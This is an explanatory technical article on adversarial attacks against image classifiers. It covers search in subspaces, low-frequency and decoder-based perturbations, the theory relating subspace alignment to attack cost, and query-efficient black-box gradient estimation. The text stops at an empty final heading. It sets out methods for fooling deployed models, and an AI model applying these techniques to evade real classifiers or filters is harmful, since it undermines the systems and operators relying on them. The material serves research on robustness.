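# Adversarial attacks in reduced search spaces: subspaces, dimensionality reduction and attention guidance

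## What an adversarial attack searches over, and what it means to shrink the search

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err. A classifier might correctly label a photograph of a cat, then label it a toaster after someone adds a faint pattern, although a person would struggle to tell the two pictures apart. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example, and the added pattern is called the perturbation. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to early work on spam filters and reports that two groups independently used gradients to build adversarial examples against neural networks in 2013. NIST considers designing a model that resists such attacks and stays accurate to be an open problem still.

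The space of possible perturbations is very large. Classifiers often receive images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, at 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so one image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and an attacker can slightly raise or lower any combination of them. Many attacks search only part of this space, such as smooth patterns, a few regions of the image, or directions that worked against another model. It is not obvious why this should ever help, since it leaves the attacker with fewer options.

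### Budgets, norms and access

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues) gives the usual formal definition. Let $x$ be an input with $d$ coordinates, $y$ its label and $f$ the model. Then $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if $f(x) = y$, $f(x') \neq y$, and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is less than a limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget.

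Two norms are commonly used to measure distance. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 image by 0.05 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of 25.89. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) used that L2 value as the threshold for deciding whether an attack had succeeded. The same L2 budget would also let about 670 values change by the full range if the rest stayed the same, which an L-infinity limit of 0.05 would not allow. Neither norm matches human vision well. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) found that smooth patterns within a standard L-infinity budget of 16/255 were plainly visible.

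Attackers also differ in what they can learn about the target. In a white-box attack, they know the model's internals and can compute its gradients, which measure how fast the model's error grows as each input coordinate changes. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and each submission counts as one query. Black-box attacks are score-based if the model returns its confidence in its answers, and decision-based if it returns only the final label. The goal varies too. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder.

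### The attack as an optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $L$ its loss, which is high when the model's output is far from the correct label $y$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every allowed perturbation. Under an L2 budget it is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, and under an L-infinity budget it is a cube, also called a ball.

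The standard white-box method for this problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) Its L-infinity version repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right)$$

The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point near it, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves every coordinate by a small step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any coordinate that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a coordinate that starts at its original value and keeps moving the same way reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. The attacker repeats this until the model makes an error or the steps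 run out, and may then restart from another random point. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

Some attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call these minimum-norm attacks, to distinguish them from fixed-budget attacks like PGD. Black-box attackers face the same optimisation problems without access to the gradient. They estimate it from queries, move along the boundary between two labels by trial and error, or build the perturbation on their own reference model and hope that it also works on the target.

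### Three kinds of restriction

The simplest way to shrink the search is to confine the perturbation to a linear subspace. The attacker picks $k$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and allows only

$$\delta = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_k v_k$$

so that the unknowns are the $k$ numbers $c_i$. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, used smooth cosine waves as the directions. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each side of the image leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 unknowns out of 150,528. A white-box attack adapts to this easily: compute the full gradient, discard the part that lies outside the subspace, and step along what remains. Everything then hangs on how much remains. If the gradient happens to be perpendicular to all $k$ directions, the attacker has nothing to follow.

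Another option is to change only some of the coordinates, such as a handful of pixels, a region of an image or a few words in a sentence. A set of pixels fixed in advance is a linear subspace whose directions are single coordinates, and Godfrey and colleagues treat it that way when they compare random sets of pixels with random sets of perpendicular directions. In practice, attackers usually choose new coordinates for each input, so the choice becomes part of the search. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) gives the extreme case, in which changing one pixel was enough to push 68.36% of test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pictures, and 16.04% of ImageNet test images into at least one wrong class. The attack limits only the number of changed pixels, so the chosen pixel may change a great deal. Text needs a similar approach because words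 are discrete, so an attacker can replace, insert or delete a word but cannot add 0.05 to it.

A third approach builds the perturbation with a decoder, a function $D$ that turns a short code into a full-sized pattern. The attacker searches over codes $\delta'$ and submits $x + D(\delta')$. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) tried two decoders in *AutoZOOM*. One was the decoding half of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images to short codes and rebuild them. The other was an ordinary image resizer, which enlarges a small pattern. Resizing is linear, so its outputs form a linear subspace, which is not a new kind of search space. The outputs of a neural decoder form a curved set, and the sum of two outputs need not be an output.

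Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, trained a decoder on gradients from a reference model. Their attack decodes random codes into directions, uses those directions to estimate a step, takes the step and repeats. They describe the search as confined to a low-dimensional space. Each sampled direction does come from the decoder, but the sum of many steps can fall outside the decoder's range, so the search is less confined than it would be with a fixed set of $k$ directions.

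### Restriction and reweighting

Some methods that look like restrictions leave the whole space open and only change the order or the odds in which the attacker tries things. Brunner and colleagues built on the Boundary Attack, a decision-based method that starts from an image the model already labels as the attacker wants and creeps towards the original image, testing random sideways steps as it goes. They mixed each random step $\eta$ with a direction $\eta_{PG}$ taken from a reference model's gradient:

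$$\eta_{biased} = (1 - w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}$$

For any weight $w$ below 1, the samples concentrate around the reference model's suggestion but "still cover the rest of the search space", as they put it, though more sparsely. At $w = 1$, the sampling is no longer random and the attack follows only the reference model. They found that values of $w$ up to 0.5 generally worked well.

A misleading reference model slows a reweighted attack by wasting many queries, but a badly chosen subspace may contain no adversarial example within the budget, in which case no number of queries will help.

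A single method can both reweight the search space and shrink it. Brunner and colleagues also multiplied each random step, pixel by pixel, by the current difference between the adversarial and original images, so that the attack takes larger steps where the images differ more. This only reweights most pixels, but where the images agree exactly, the multiplier is zero. If the attacker uses this mask alone, those pixels stay fixed for the rest of the run.

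### Why a smaller space could ever help

Every perturbation in a subset also belongs to the full space. If $\mathcal{S}'$ is a part of $\mathcal{S}$, then

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}'} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \le \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

and by the same reasoning the smallest successful perturbation in the subset is never smaller than the smallest one overall. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, make the argument about inputs instead of losses. Let $C$ be the region of inputs to which a two-class model gives the label the attacker wants. Write $C_V^\varepsilon$ for all the inputs that a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ inside the subspace $V$ can carry into $C$, and $C^\varepsilon$ for the same set without the restriction to $V$. Then

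$$C \subseteq C_V^\varepsilon \subseteq C^\varepsilon$$

They define the fooling rate of $V$ as the success rate of the best possible attacker restricted to $V$. Because $V$ lies inside the full space, this rate can equal the full-space rate but not exceed it.

So an attacker with a perfect optimiser gains nothing by narrowing the search. Yet papers regularly report restricted attacks that beat unrestricted ones. If both have the same budget, the unrestricted attack must have missed a better solution in its search space.

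One reason to shrink the search is that queries are limited. Guo and colleagues report that a white-box attack on an ImageNet model may need as few as 10 gradients, while black-box attacks needed on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 queries. Restricting two such black-box attacks to low frequencies cut the number of queries by a factor of two to four. In one test, *Subspace Attack* (2019) allows only 2,000 queries for each CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, so the attacker cannot try each coordinate even once. *You Only Query Once* (2021) describes a drawback of attacks that optimise a small pattern and enlarge it to the size of the image. A small pattern is quicker to optimise, but it forces a rigid structure on the perturbation and may lower the success rate.

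Optimisers can also stall or run out of steps, though it is less clear how much this matters in the white-box case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the perturbations were far apart and nearly orthogonal. This suggests that one run is about as good as another, although they concede that rare, much better solutions could still exist. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 white-box attacks and scored each against the smallest perturbation that any of them had found. None reached 100%, but the best attack in each norm scored between about 93% and 98% on CIFAR-10 and about 98% or more on ImageNet, so restricting the search could improve little on these attacks. There is far more room to improve on poor implementations. One attack's score on CIFAR-10 fell from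 90.9% in its original code to about 26% in a widely available library. If a restricted attack beats a baseline that weak, the result may be very little evidence that the restriction helps.

Sharma and colleagues tested low-frequency attacks on an ImageNet model that had been through adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data. Confining an untargeted attack to low frequencies made it more effective with one gradient step, but this advantage disappeared with ten. They write that "constraining the space only limits the attack" once the unrestricted attack has enough steps to succeed consistently.

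In a transfer attack, the attacker maximises the loss of a reference model in order to raise the loss of a different target model. The inequality above still holds for each model separately, but the best perturbation for the reference model may exploit quirks that the target does not share. A restriction that rules out those quirks can therefore help even if the optimiser is perfect. Sharma and colleagues describe finding an adversarial example as an optimisation problem and finding a transferable one as a generalisation problem. They also ask whether the gain comes from searching a smaller space or from searching that particular one, which may be the most useful question about any of these methods.

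### Success rate, queries and distortion

Papers measure an attack in three main ways. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds within its budget. The query count is how many inputs the attacker had to submit. Distortion is the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found, and papers usually give its median, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. An improvement in one need not show up in the others. Take an invented case, with two black-box attacks on the same 100 images and an L2 budget of 3:

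| | Full-space attack | Restricted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Successes within 10,000 queries | 95 | 80 |
| Successes within 1,000 queries | 5 | 45 |
| Median queries among successes | 6,000 | 900 |
| Median distortion after 10,000 queries | 1.5 | 2.2 |

A paper that capped attacks at 1,000 queries would report that restricting the search raises the success rate ninefold, while one with a cap of 10,000 would report a drop of 15 points. The full-space attack is preferable for someone who wants faint perturbations, but not for someone who pays for each query. The third row also makes the restricted attack look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the 20 images on which that attack failed, which are probably hard ones that would have used the most queries.

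Guo and colleagues ran a strong white-box attack in the full space and in three nested low-frequency subspaces. Reducing the search from 150,528 dimensions to 2,352 left the success rate at 100%, but distortion, measured as the mean squared error of the perturbation, grew by a factor of about 2.5, from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵. At 588 dimensions, the success rate fell to 95.5% and the error rose to 1.61 × 10⁻⁴. At 147 dimensions, the success rate fell to 56%, yet the error dipped slightly, to 1.56 × 10⁻⁴. For any one image, a smaller nested subspace cannot contain a fainter solution than the larger one, so the most likely explanation for the dip is that the average covers only the images on which the attack still worked.

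## How much success is lost when the perturbation is confined to a subspace

When Guo and colleagues confined their white-box attack to 2,352 low-frequency dimensions, it needed a perturbation only about 1.6 times as long in L2 as the unrestricted attack did. In theory, 2,352 randomly chosen dimensions would require one eight times as long as the unrestricted perturbation. The difference comes from how much of the model's gradient each subspace contains. To isolate the effect of the restriction, suppose that the attacker can compute gradients and has unlimited steps.

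### The cost in a linear model

A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its output $f(x) = w^\top x - b$ is positive for one class and negative for the other, and its gradient is $w$ everywhere. An input with a positive output lies at distance $f(x)/\|w\|$ from the boundary, and the shortest path to the boundary is in the direction $-w$.

An attacker confined to a subspace $V$ usually cannot take that route. The best one available runs against $\Pi_V w$, the projection of $w$ onto $V$. Each unit of movement along it lowers the output by $\|\Pi_V w\|$ instead of $\|w\|$, so the shortest successful perturbation in $V$ has length

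$$\frac{f(x)}{\|\Pi_V w\|} = \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|}, \qquad \text{where } a = \frac{\|\Pi_V w\|}{\|w\|}$$

$a$ measures how well the subspace aligns with the gradient, and $a^2$ is the share of the gradient's squared L2 norm that lies inside the subspace. To succeed on the same inputs as before, the attacker needs $1/a$ times the L2 budget, and if $a$ is zero, no budget is enough.

For a random $k$-dimensional subspace, the alignment $a$ is typically close to $\sqrt{k/d}$. By symmetry, projecting a fixed gradient onto such a subspace amounts to taking a random vector of length 1 and keeping its first $k$ coordinates. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and each has the same average, so the first $k$ squares add up to $k/d$ on average, and $a$ is the square root of their sum.

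An ImageNet input has $d = 150{,}528$ coordinates. A random subspace with $k = 1{,}505$, or 1% of the dimensions, has an alignment of about 0.1 with the gradient, so the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as large as in the full space. A subspace that holds 64% of the squared gradient norm has an alignment of 0.8, so the perturbation only has to be 1.25 times as large, whether the subspace has 1,505 dimensions or five. If the decision boundary is 0.5 away in the full space, the attacker needs a perturbation of about 5 in the random subspace and 0.625 in the aligned one.

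A particular random subspace could happen to have low alignment. A lemma from Dohmatob and colleagues bounds that risk. For any $t$ between 0 and $\sqrt{k/d}$, the alignment is at least $\sqrt{k/d} - t$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t^2 d/2}$. In the ImageNet example, setting $t = 0.01$ gives a 99.9% chance that the alignment is at least 0.09, so the attacker will almost certainly need no more than about 11 times the budget. The bound is much weaker in small input spaces. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, so a subspace with 1% of the dimensions has about eight, and the lemma guarantees only a 25% chance that the alignment exceeds 0.05.

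### Measurements on real networks

The square-root rule describes neural networks well, which is a little surprising because they are not linear. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) searched random subspaces for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which they call semi-random noise. They tested 1,000 inputs on each of four networks and divided the length of each perturbation by that of the smallest one they could find in the full space. The table shows that ratio as a multiple of the predicted $\sqrt{d/k}$, with its standard deviation. A value of 1 means the prediction was exact.

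| Network and dataset | k = d/4 | k = d/16 | k = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages never miss by more than 10%. The scatter is widest on MNIST with eight dimensions, as one would expect from the lemma.

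Fawzi and colleagues also proved that the rule holds approximately when the boundary is somewhat curved. They define curvature as $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at every point, on both sides. Their theorem requires $R$ to be at least about $5d/k$ times the distance from the input to the boundary, or 500 times that distance for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions. If this holds for every class whose boundary is reasonably close, the restricted perturbation is between 0.875 and 1.45 times the predicted length, up to factors that approach 1 as $k$ grows.

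They could not measure this curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where the regions of different classes met. Each slice contained the worst-case perturbation and one random direction, which may have made the boundary look flatter than it is. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, later measured curvature in CIFAR-10 networks and found it notably larger within subspaces of adversarial directions than within random ones. So the evidence for $\sqrt{d/k}$ in random subspaces is good, but the $1/a$ rule may be less accurate for the well-aligned subspaces an attacker would want.

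Fawzi and colleagues tried one non-random subspace, built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". With $d/k$ equal to 228, the square-root rule would predict a perturbation 15 times the minimum length. The attack found a combination of these words that made the network label the image a pineapple, and the altered image looked the same as the original.

### From a larger budget to a lower success rate

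Alignment determines how much more budget an attacker needs in a subspace, but the number of successes lost at the same budget also depends on how far the inputs lie from the boundary. In the linear model, a full-space attack with budget $\varepsilon$ succeeds on every input within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, while a restricted attack with alignment $a$ succeeds on every input within $a\varepsilon$. The loss is the share of inputs whose distance from the boundary is between $a\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

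Dohmatob and colleagues work through a case in which this share is easy to calculate. Each input coordinate is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and a flat boundary passes through the origin. The distance from an input to the boundary is then the absolute value of a single normal draw, however many dimensions there are. Applying their formula to the two ImageNet-sized subspaces from before gives these success rates:

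| L2 budget | Full space | Subspace with 64% of the squared gradient | Random subspace, k = 1,505 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 31% | 4% |
| 2 | 95% | 89% | 16% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 38% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

Confining the perturbation to the random subspace lowers the attacker's success rate by almost 80 percentage points at a budget of 2 and by about 5 points at a budget of 20, so a paper could correctly report either loss, depending on the budget it used. A budget of 20 is about 20 times the typical boundary distance, but only about 5% of the length of a typical input, which is $\sqrt{d}$, or 388, in this example. Dohmatob and colleagues make the same point with an even smaller subspace. With $k = \sqrt{d}$ random dimensions (388 here) and a budget of $d^{1/4}$ (19.7 here), an attacker flips about 68% of the inputs.

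### The drop below a tenth of the dimensions

Godfrey and colleagues measured success rates directly. They ran projected gradient descent in random subspaces of different sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that success depended on budget and dimension through a single quantity:

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Here $p$ identifies the norm that limits the perturbation. For L2, both $p$ and $q$ are 2, so the effective budget is proportional to $\sqrt{k/d}$. For L-infinity, $q$ is 1, so it is proportional to $k/d$.

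A linear model explains the exponent. If the attacker can change only $k$ randomly chosen coordinates out of $d$, then by Hölder's inequality a perturbation with $p$-norm $\varepsilon$ can change the output by at most $\varepsilon$ times the $q$-norm of the gradient on those coordinates. When the gradient's entries are of broadly similar size, those coordinates hold a share $k/d$ of the sum of $|g_i|^q$, so the maximum change falls to $(k/d)^{1/q}$ of its full-space value. Under an L-infinity constraint, every coordinate can move by $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so an attacker with a tenth of the coordinates gets a tenth of the effect, and a budget of 8/255 has the same effect as 0.8/255 on all coordinates. With 1% of the coordinates, the attacker needs 100 times the L-infinity budget but only ten times the L2 budget to match the full-space effect.

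(The argument breaks down at $p = 1$. The best L1 perturbation puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest gradient, so a random choice of coordinates costs nothing if it includes that one and possibly a lot if it does not.)

Success fell markedly once the subspace had fewer than about 10% of the dimensions. The formula implies that this threshold depends on the perturbation budget, so it is not a fixed property of neural networks. If success collapses when the effective budget falls below some level $e$, the critical share of dimensions is $(e/\varepsilon)^q$. If that share is 10% for one L2 budget, doubling the budget lowers it to 2.5% and halving the budget raises it to 40%. For L-infinity, the same changes give 5% and 20%.

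Attacks can succeed with far fewer than 10% of the dimensions. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a black-box attack that perturbs as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet image, or 1.1% of the dimensions, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. For that fraction, the square-root rule predicts a perturbation about 9.5 times the minimum. SimBA's success is compatible with this prediction if its perturbation budget was large compared with the distance to the nearest boundary. A threshold in dimensions is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how the budget compares with that distance.

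### When the gradient points in different directions

In a nonlinear model, the gradient direction changes from one input to the next, so a fixed subspace may suit some inputs and be useless for others. Dohmatob and colleagues handle this with a definition. Let $\eta(x)$ be the gradient at $x$ scaled to length 1, and let $X$ be a random input from the class under attack. A subspace $V$ is adversarially $(\alpha, \delta)$-viable if

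$$P\big(\|\Pi_V\, \eta(X)\| \ge \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

In words, the alignment is at least $\alpha$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. If $V$ is random, the probability is also over the choice of subspace. The lemma on random subspaces gives such a bound with $\alpha = \sqrt{k/d} - t$.

The paper's next theorem concerns subspaces that an attacker chooses from the gradients. Average the outer product $\eta(X)\eta(X)^\top$ over the inputs and take the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions along which gradients concentrate most. Since every $\eta(X)$ has length 1, all the eigenvalues together add up to 1, and the sum of the first $k$, written $s_k$, is the average share of the squared gradient that the subspace holds. The theorem states that for any $\alpha$ below $\sqrt{s_k}$, this subspace is viable with

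$$\delta = \frac{1 - s_k}{1 - \alpha^2}$$

(Dohmatob and colleagues call the matrix a covariance, but their proof needs the version without the mean subtracted. In a linear model all gradients point the same way, so subtracting the mean would leave a matrix of zeros.)

In the earlier example, each attack needs 1.25 times the budget if the subspace holds 64% of every input's squared gradient. But if 64% is only an average, the theorem guarantees an alignment of at least 0.5 on just 52% of inputs and gives no guarantee for an alignment of 0.8. The subspace could capture the whole gradient for 64% of inputs and none of it for the rest. In that case, if the model is locally linear, no increase in budget would make the attack succeed on the other 36%. Papers that report only the share of gradient variance in a subspace do not show how that share is distributed across inputs.

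### What curvature adds to the cost

Even a well-aligned gradient is only a local guide, since it may change along the way. Dohmatob and colleagues first assume that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the attacker moves a distance $s$ against the projected gradient, whose length is $r = \|\Pi_V \nabla f(x)\|$, the new output is at most

$$f(x) - s r + \frac{L s^2}{2}$$

The middle term is how much $f$ would decrease if it were linear, and the last term bounds how much curvature can reduce that decrease. When $s \le r/L$, curvature cancels at most half of the decrease, so the attacker reaches the boundary whenever $f(x) \le sr/2$.

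Their main theorem turns this into a bound on the success rate. Define the margin as $m_f(x) = f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which in a linear model is the distance to the boundary. Suppose that $V$ is $(\alpha, \delta)$-viable, that the gradient has length at least $\beta$ on all but a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, and that the budget $\varepsilon$ is no more than $\alpha\beta/L$. Then the success rate of the best attacker in $V$, averaged over $V$ if it is random, is at least

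$$P\left(m_f(X) \le \frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\right) - \delta - \gamma$$

This lower bound is close to the linear formula, but with half the effective budget and a deduction for inputs where the alignment or gradient is too weak. If $f$ is convex and the alignment never exceeds $\tilde\alpha$, the success rate also has a matching upper bound of $P(m_f(X) \le \tilde\alpha\varepsilon)$. The upper bound shows that the lower bound is roughly tight in this simple case, but it has little bearing on real image classifiers because neural networks are generally not convex.

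The cap on the budget is more restrictive than it looks, because an attacker with poor alignment needs a larger budget but the theorem covers only smaller ones. At the largest permitted budget, the theorem guarantees success only for margins up to $\alpha^2\beta/(2L)$, so a drop in alignment from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the guaranteed range a hundredfold. Fawzi and colleagues' curvature condition behaves in the same way, because its $k/d$ term is the squared alignment of a random subspace. Some cap is unavoidable, because if the target region is a ball, an attacker confined to a lower-dimensional subspace may miss it however large the budget.

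Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradient of such a network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite $L$ exists. For these networks, Dohmatob and colleagues instead assume that the gradient varies by at most a small amount $\theta$ within some radius of each input. Their proof then gives an effective alignment of $\alpha - \theta/\beta$ for budgets up to that radius, although the printed theorem has a different constant. They show that wide ReLU networks satisfy the assumption if every layer before the last has random weights. They report only that it appears to hold for fully trained ReLU networks.

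### Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments

They tested the bounds on two-class problems with 784 input dimensions, using three models. Two were small ReLU networks on simulated normal data, one with its initial random weights and one with only the output layer trained. The third was a fully trained LeNet that distinguished zeros from eights in MNIST. They attacked each model with the fast gradient sign method in random subspaces of several sizes, and the success rates stayed above the theoretical lower bounds in every case. The best attack would succeed at least as often as this one-step method, so this is a fair test of a lower bound.

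In a second experiment, they computed the eigenvectors from 1,000 inputs and applied the top one alone as a universal perturbation to a separate test set. Its eigenvalue was much larger than all the others, and the success rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget. One direction can work well on a problem like telling zeros from eights, where a nearly linear rule may be enough to separate the classes. It may not work as well against a model with 1,000 classes.

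Having more than two classes helps an untargeted attacker, because a subspace that contains little of the direction toward the nearest boundary may contain more of the direction toward another. Extra classes probably also make it harder to choose a single subspace for all inputs, because it has to cover more gradient directions. Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to many classes by treating each pair of classes separately, but that result is for random subspaces, so it does not address this difficulty.

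The theorem also requires viability, but attackers do not seem to need it in one case. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that if a class fills a ball uniformly, an attack can succeed in any direction, even though a random direction in an ImageNet-sized space has an alignment of only about 1/388. By their bound, moving every point by 2% of the radius in one fixed direction pushes more than 99.9% of them out of a ball with 150,528 dimensions. This fits the square-root rule better than it first appears to, because almost all the volume of such a ball lies next to its surface. The typical depth is 1/150,528 of the radius, and 388 times that is only about 0.26% of the radius.

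Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, resized the same pictures to several resolutions and found that the region each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This undermines the usual assumption that classes spread smoothly over the input space. Attacks still needed less distortion to reach a given success rate at higher resolutions, and the paper leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. The experiments varied the input dimension $d$ but let the attacker perturb the whole space, so they do not show how success changes with the subspace dimension $k$. They do suggest caution in applying a threshold such as 10% found at one resolution to another.

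### How many useful directions there are

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that, in one setting with 784 input dimensions, removing the part of the perturbations that lay along seven selected directions removed roughly two thirds of their adversarial effect. Removing the part along seven random directions made almost no difference. In a linear model, two thirds of the effect would correspond to an alignment of about 0.82, so an attacker confined to the seven selected directions would need about 1.2 times the budget. Seven random directions would hold less than 1% of the squared gradient. The method selects the directions along which the network responds most strongly, but it doesn't use the label, so they match the directions towards the decision boundary only approximately. Liu and colleagues' decoder relies on a similar claim,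 that adversarial perturbations have low rank.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled images that a CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated that these images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about ten for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions tended to be more robust. This does not contradict the seven-direction result, because they measured the extent of a whole class region, which can extend in nearly every direction even if only a few directions lead to it quickly from a given photograph. The high estimate may also partly reflect their sampling method, which started from random noise that already spreads over every dimension and stopped changing each image as soon as the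 network was confident.

Paiton and colleagues addressed the attacker's question more directly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, then for the smallest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50. In a linear model with two classes, the second search would find nothing, because moving perpendicular to the first perturbation never brings the image closer to the boundary. With ten classes, at most nine searches would succeed. They found 50 perturbations, so the rest must come from the networks' nonlinearity, which the simple alignment formula leaves out.

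The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. It was also fairly short in most of the random mixtures of the 50 directions that the researchers tried, though sometimes much longer. They left out boundary points with pixel values outside the valid range, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinarily trained network. Distant points are more likely to fall outside that range, so the real distances for the mixtures are probably somewhat longer. Along the individual directions, the perturbations became noticeable at around the 20th for an adversarially trained network, and only after the 50th for an ordinary one.

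## How a subspace reduces the number of queries an attack needs

Black-box attacks often use most of their queries to estimate the gradient. Restricting the search to a subspace leaves fewer gradient components to estimate, so an attack can need far fewer queries, even though its perturbations become larger.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can calculate the loss at any input. Take a direction $u$ of length 1 and a small step $\sigma$. The finite difference

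$$\frac{L(x + \sigma u) - L(x)}{\sigma} \approx \nabla L(x) \cdot u$$

gives the slope of the loss along $u$. It costs one query per direction, plus one query for $L(x)$, which all the directions share.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient by changing one colour value at a time, once upwards and once downwards. At two queries per value, one full gradient for a 299 by 299 image would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO estimates the slope for 128 randomly chosen values, updates those and picks another 128.

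Natural evolution strategies, or NES, change every pixel at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, drew $n$ directions $u_i$ from a normal distribution and computed

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i) - F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where $F$ is the model's probability for the class the attacker wants. Directions with a steep slope get a large weight. The attacker then takes a PGD step using the sign of $\hat g$. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, 99.2% of targeted attacks succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about a fiftieth of what ZOO's formula needs for one full gradient.

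Rough estimates like these are enough because an attack can succeed with an inaccurate gradient. In *Prior Convictions* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry ran the fast gradient sign method with the correct sign on a random 20% of coordinates and random signs on the rest. The attack still fooled the model on more than 60% of images.

The bandit attack carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next. At each step, it uses two queries to test whether adding or subtracting a random direction improves the estimate, adjusts the estimate accordingly, and then uses it to change the image.

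### Estimating a gradient from labels

When the model returns only a label, most small changes to the input have no visible effect. Close to the decision boundary, however, about half of all small random steps flip the label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built an attack on this. A binary search between the original image and one that the model already gets wrong finds a point $x_t$ next to the boundary. The attacker adds $B$ random steps of length $\delta$ to that point and computes

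$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the label is still adversarial and $-1$ if it is not. Components along the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves an estimate of the direction that leads away from it. The attacker steps that way, then searches back towards the original image for a closer boundary point. Each round uses a fresh batch, with 100 steps in the first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. On ImageNet, 5,000 queries brought the median L2 distance of untargeted attacks down to 2.30, compared with 31.95 for the Boundary Attack.

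### The gain from sampling in a subspace

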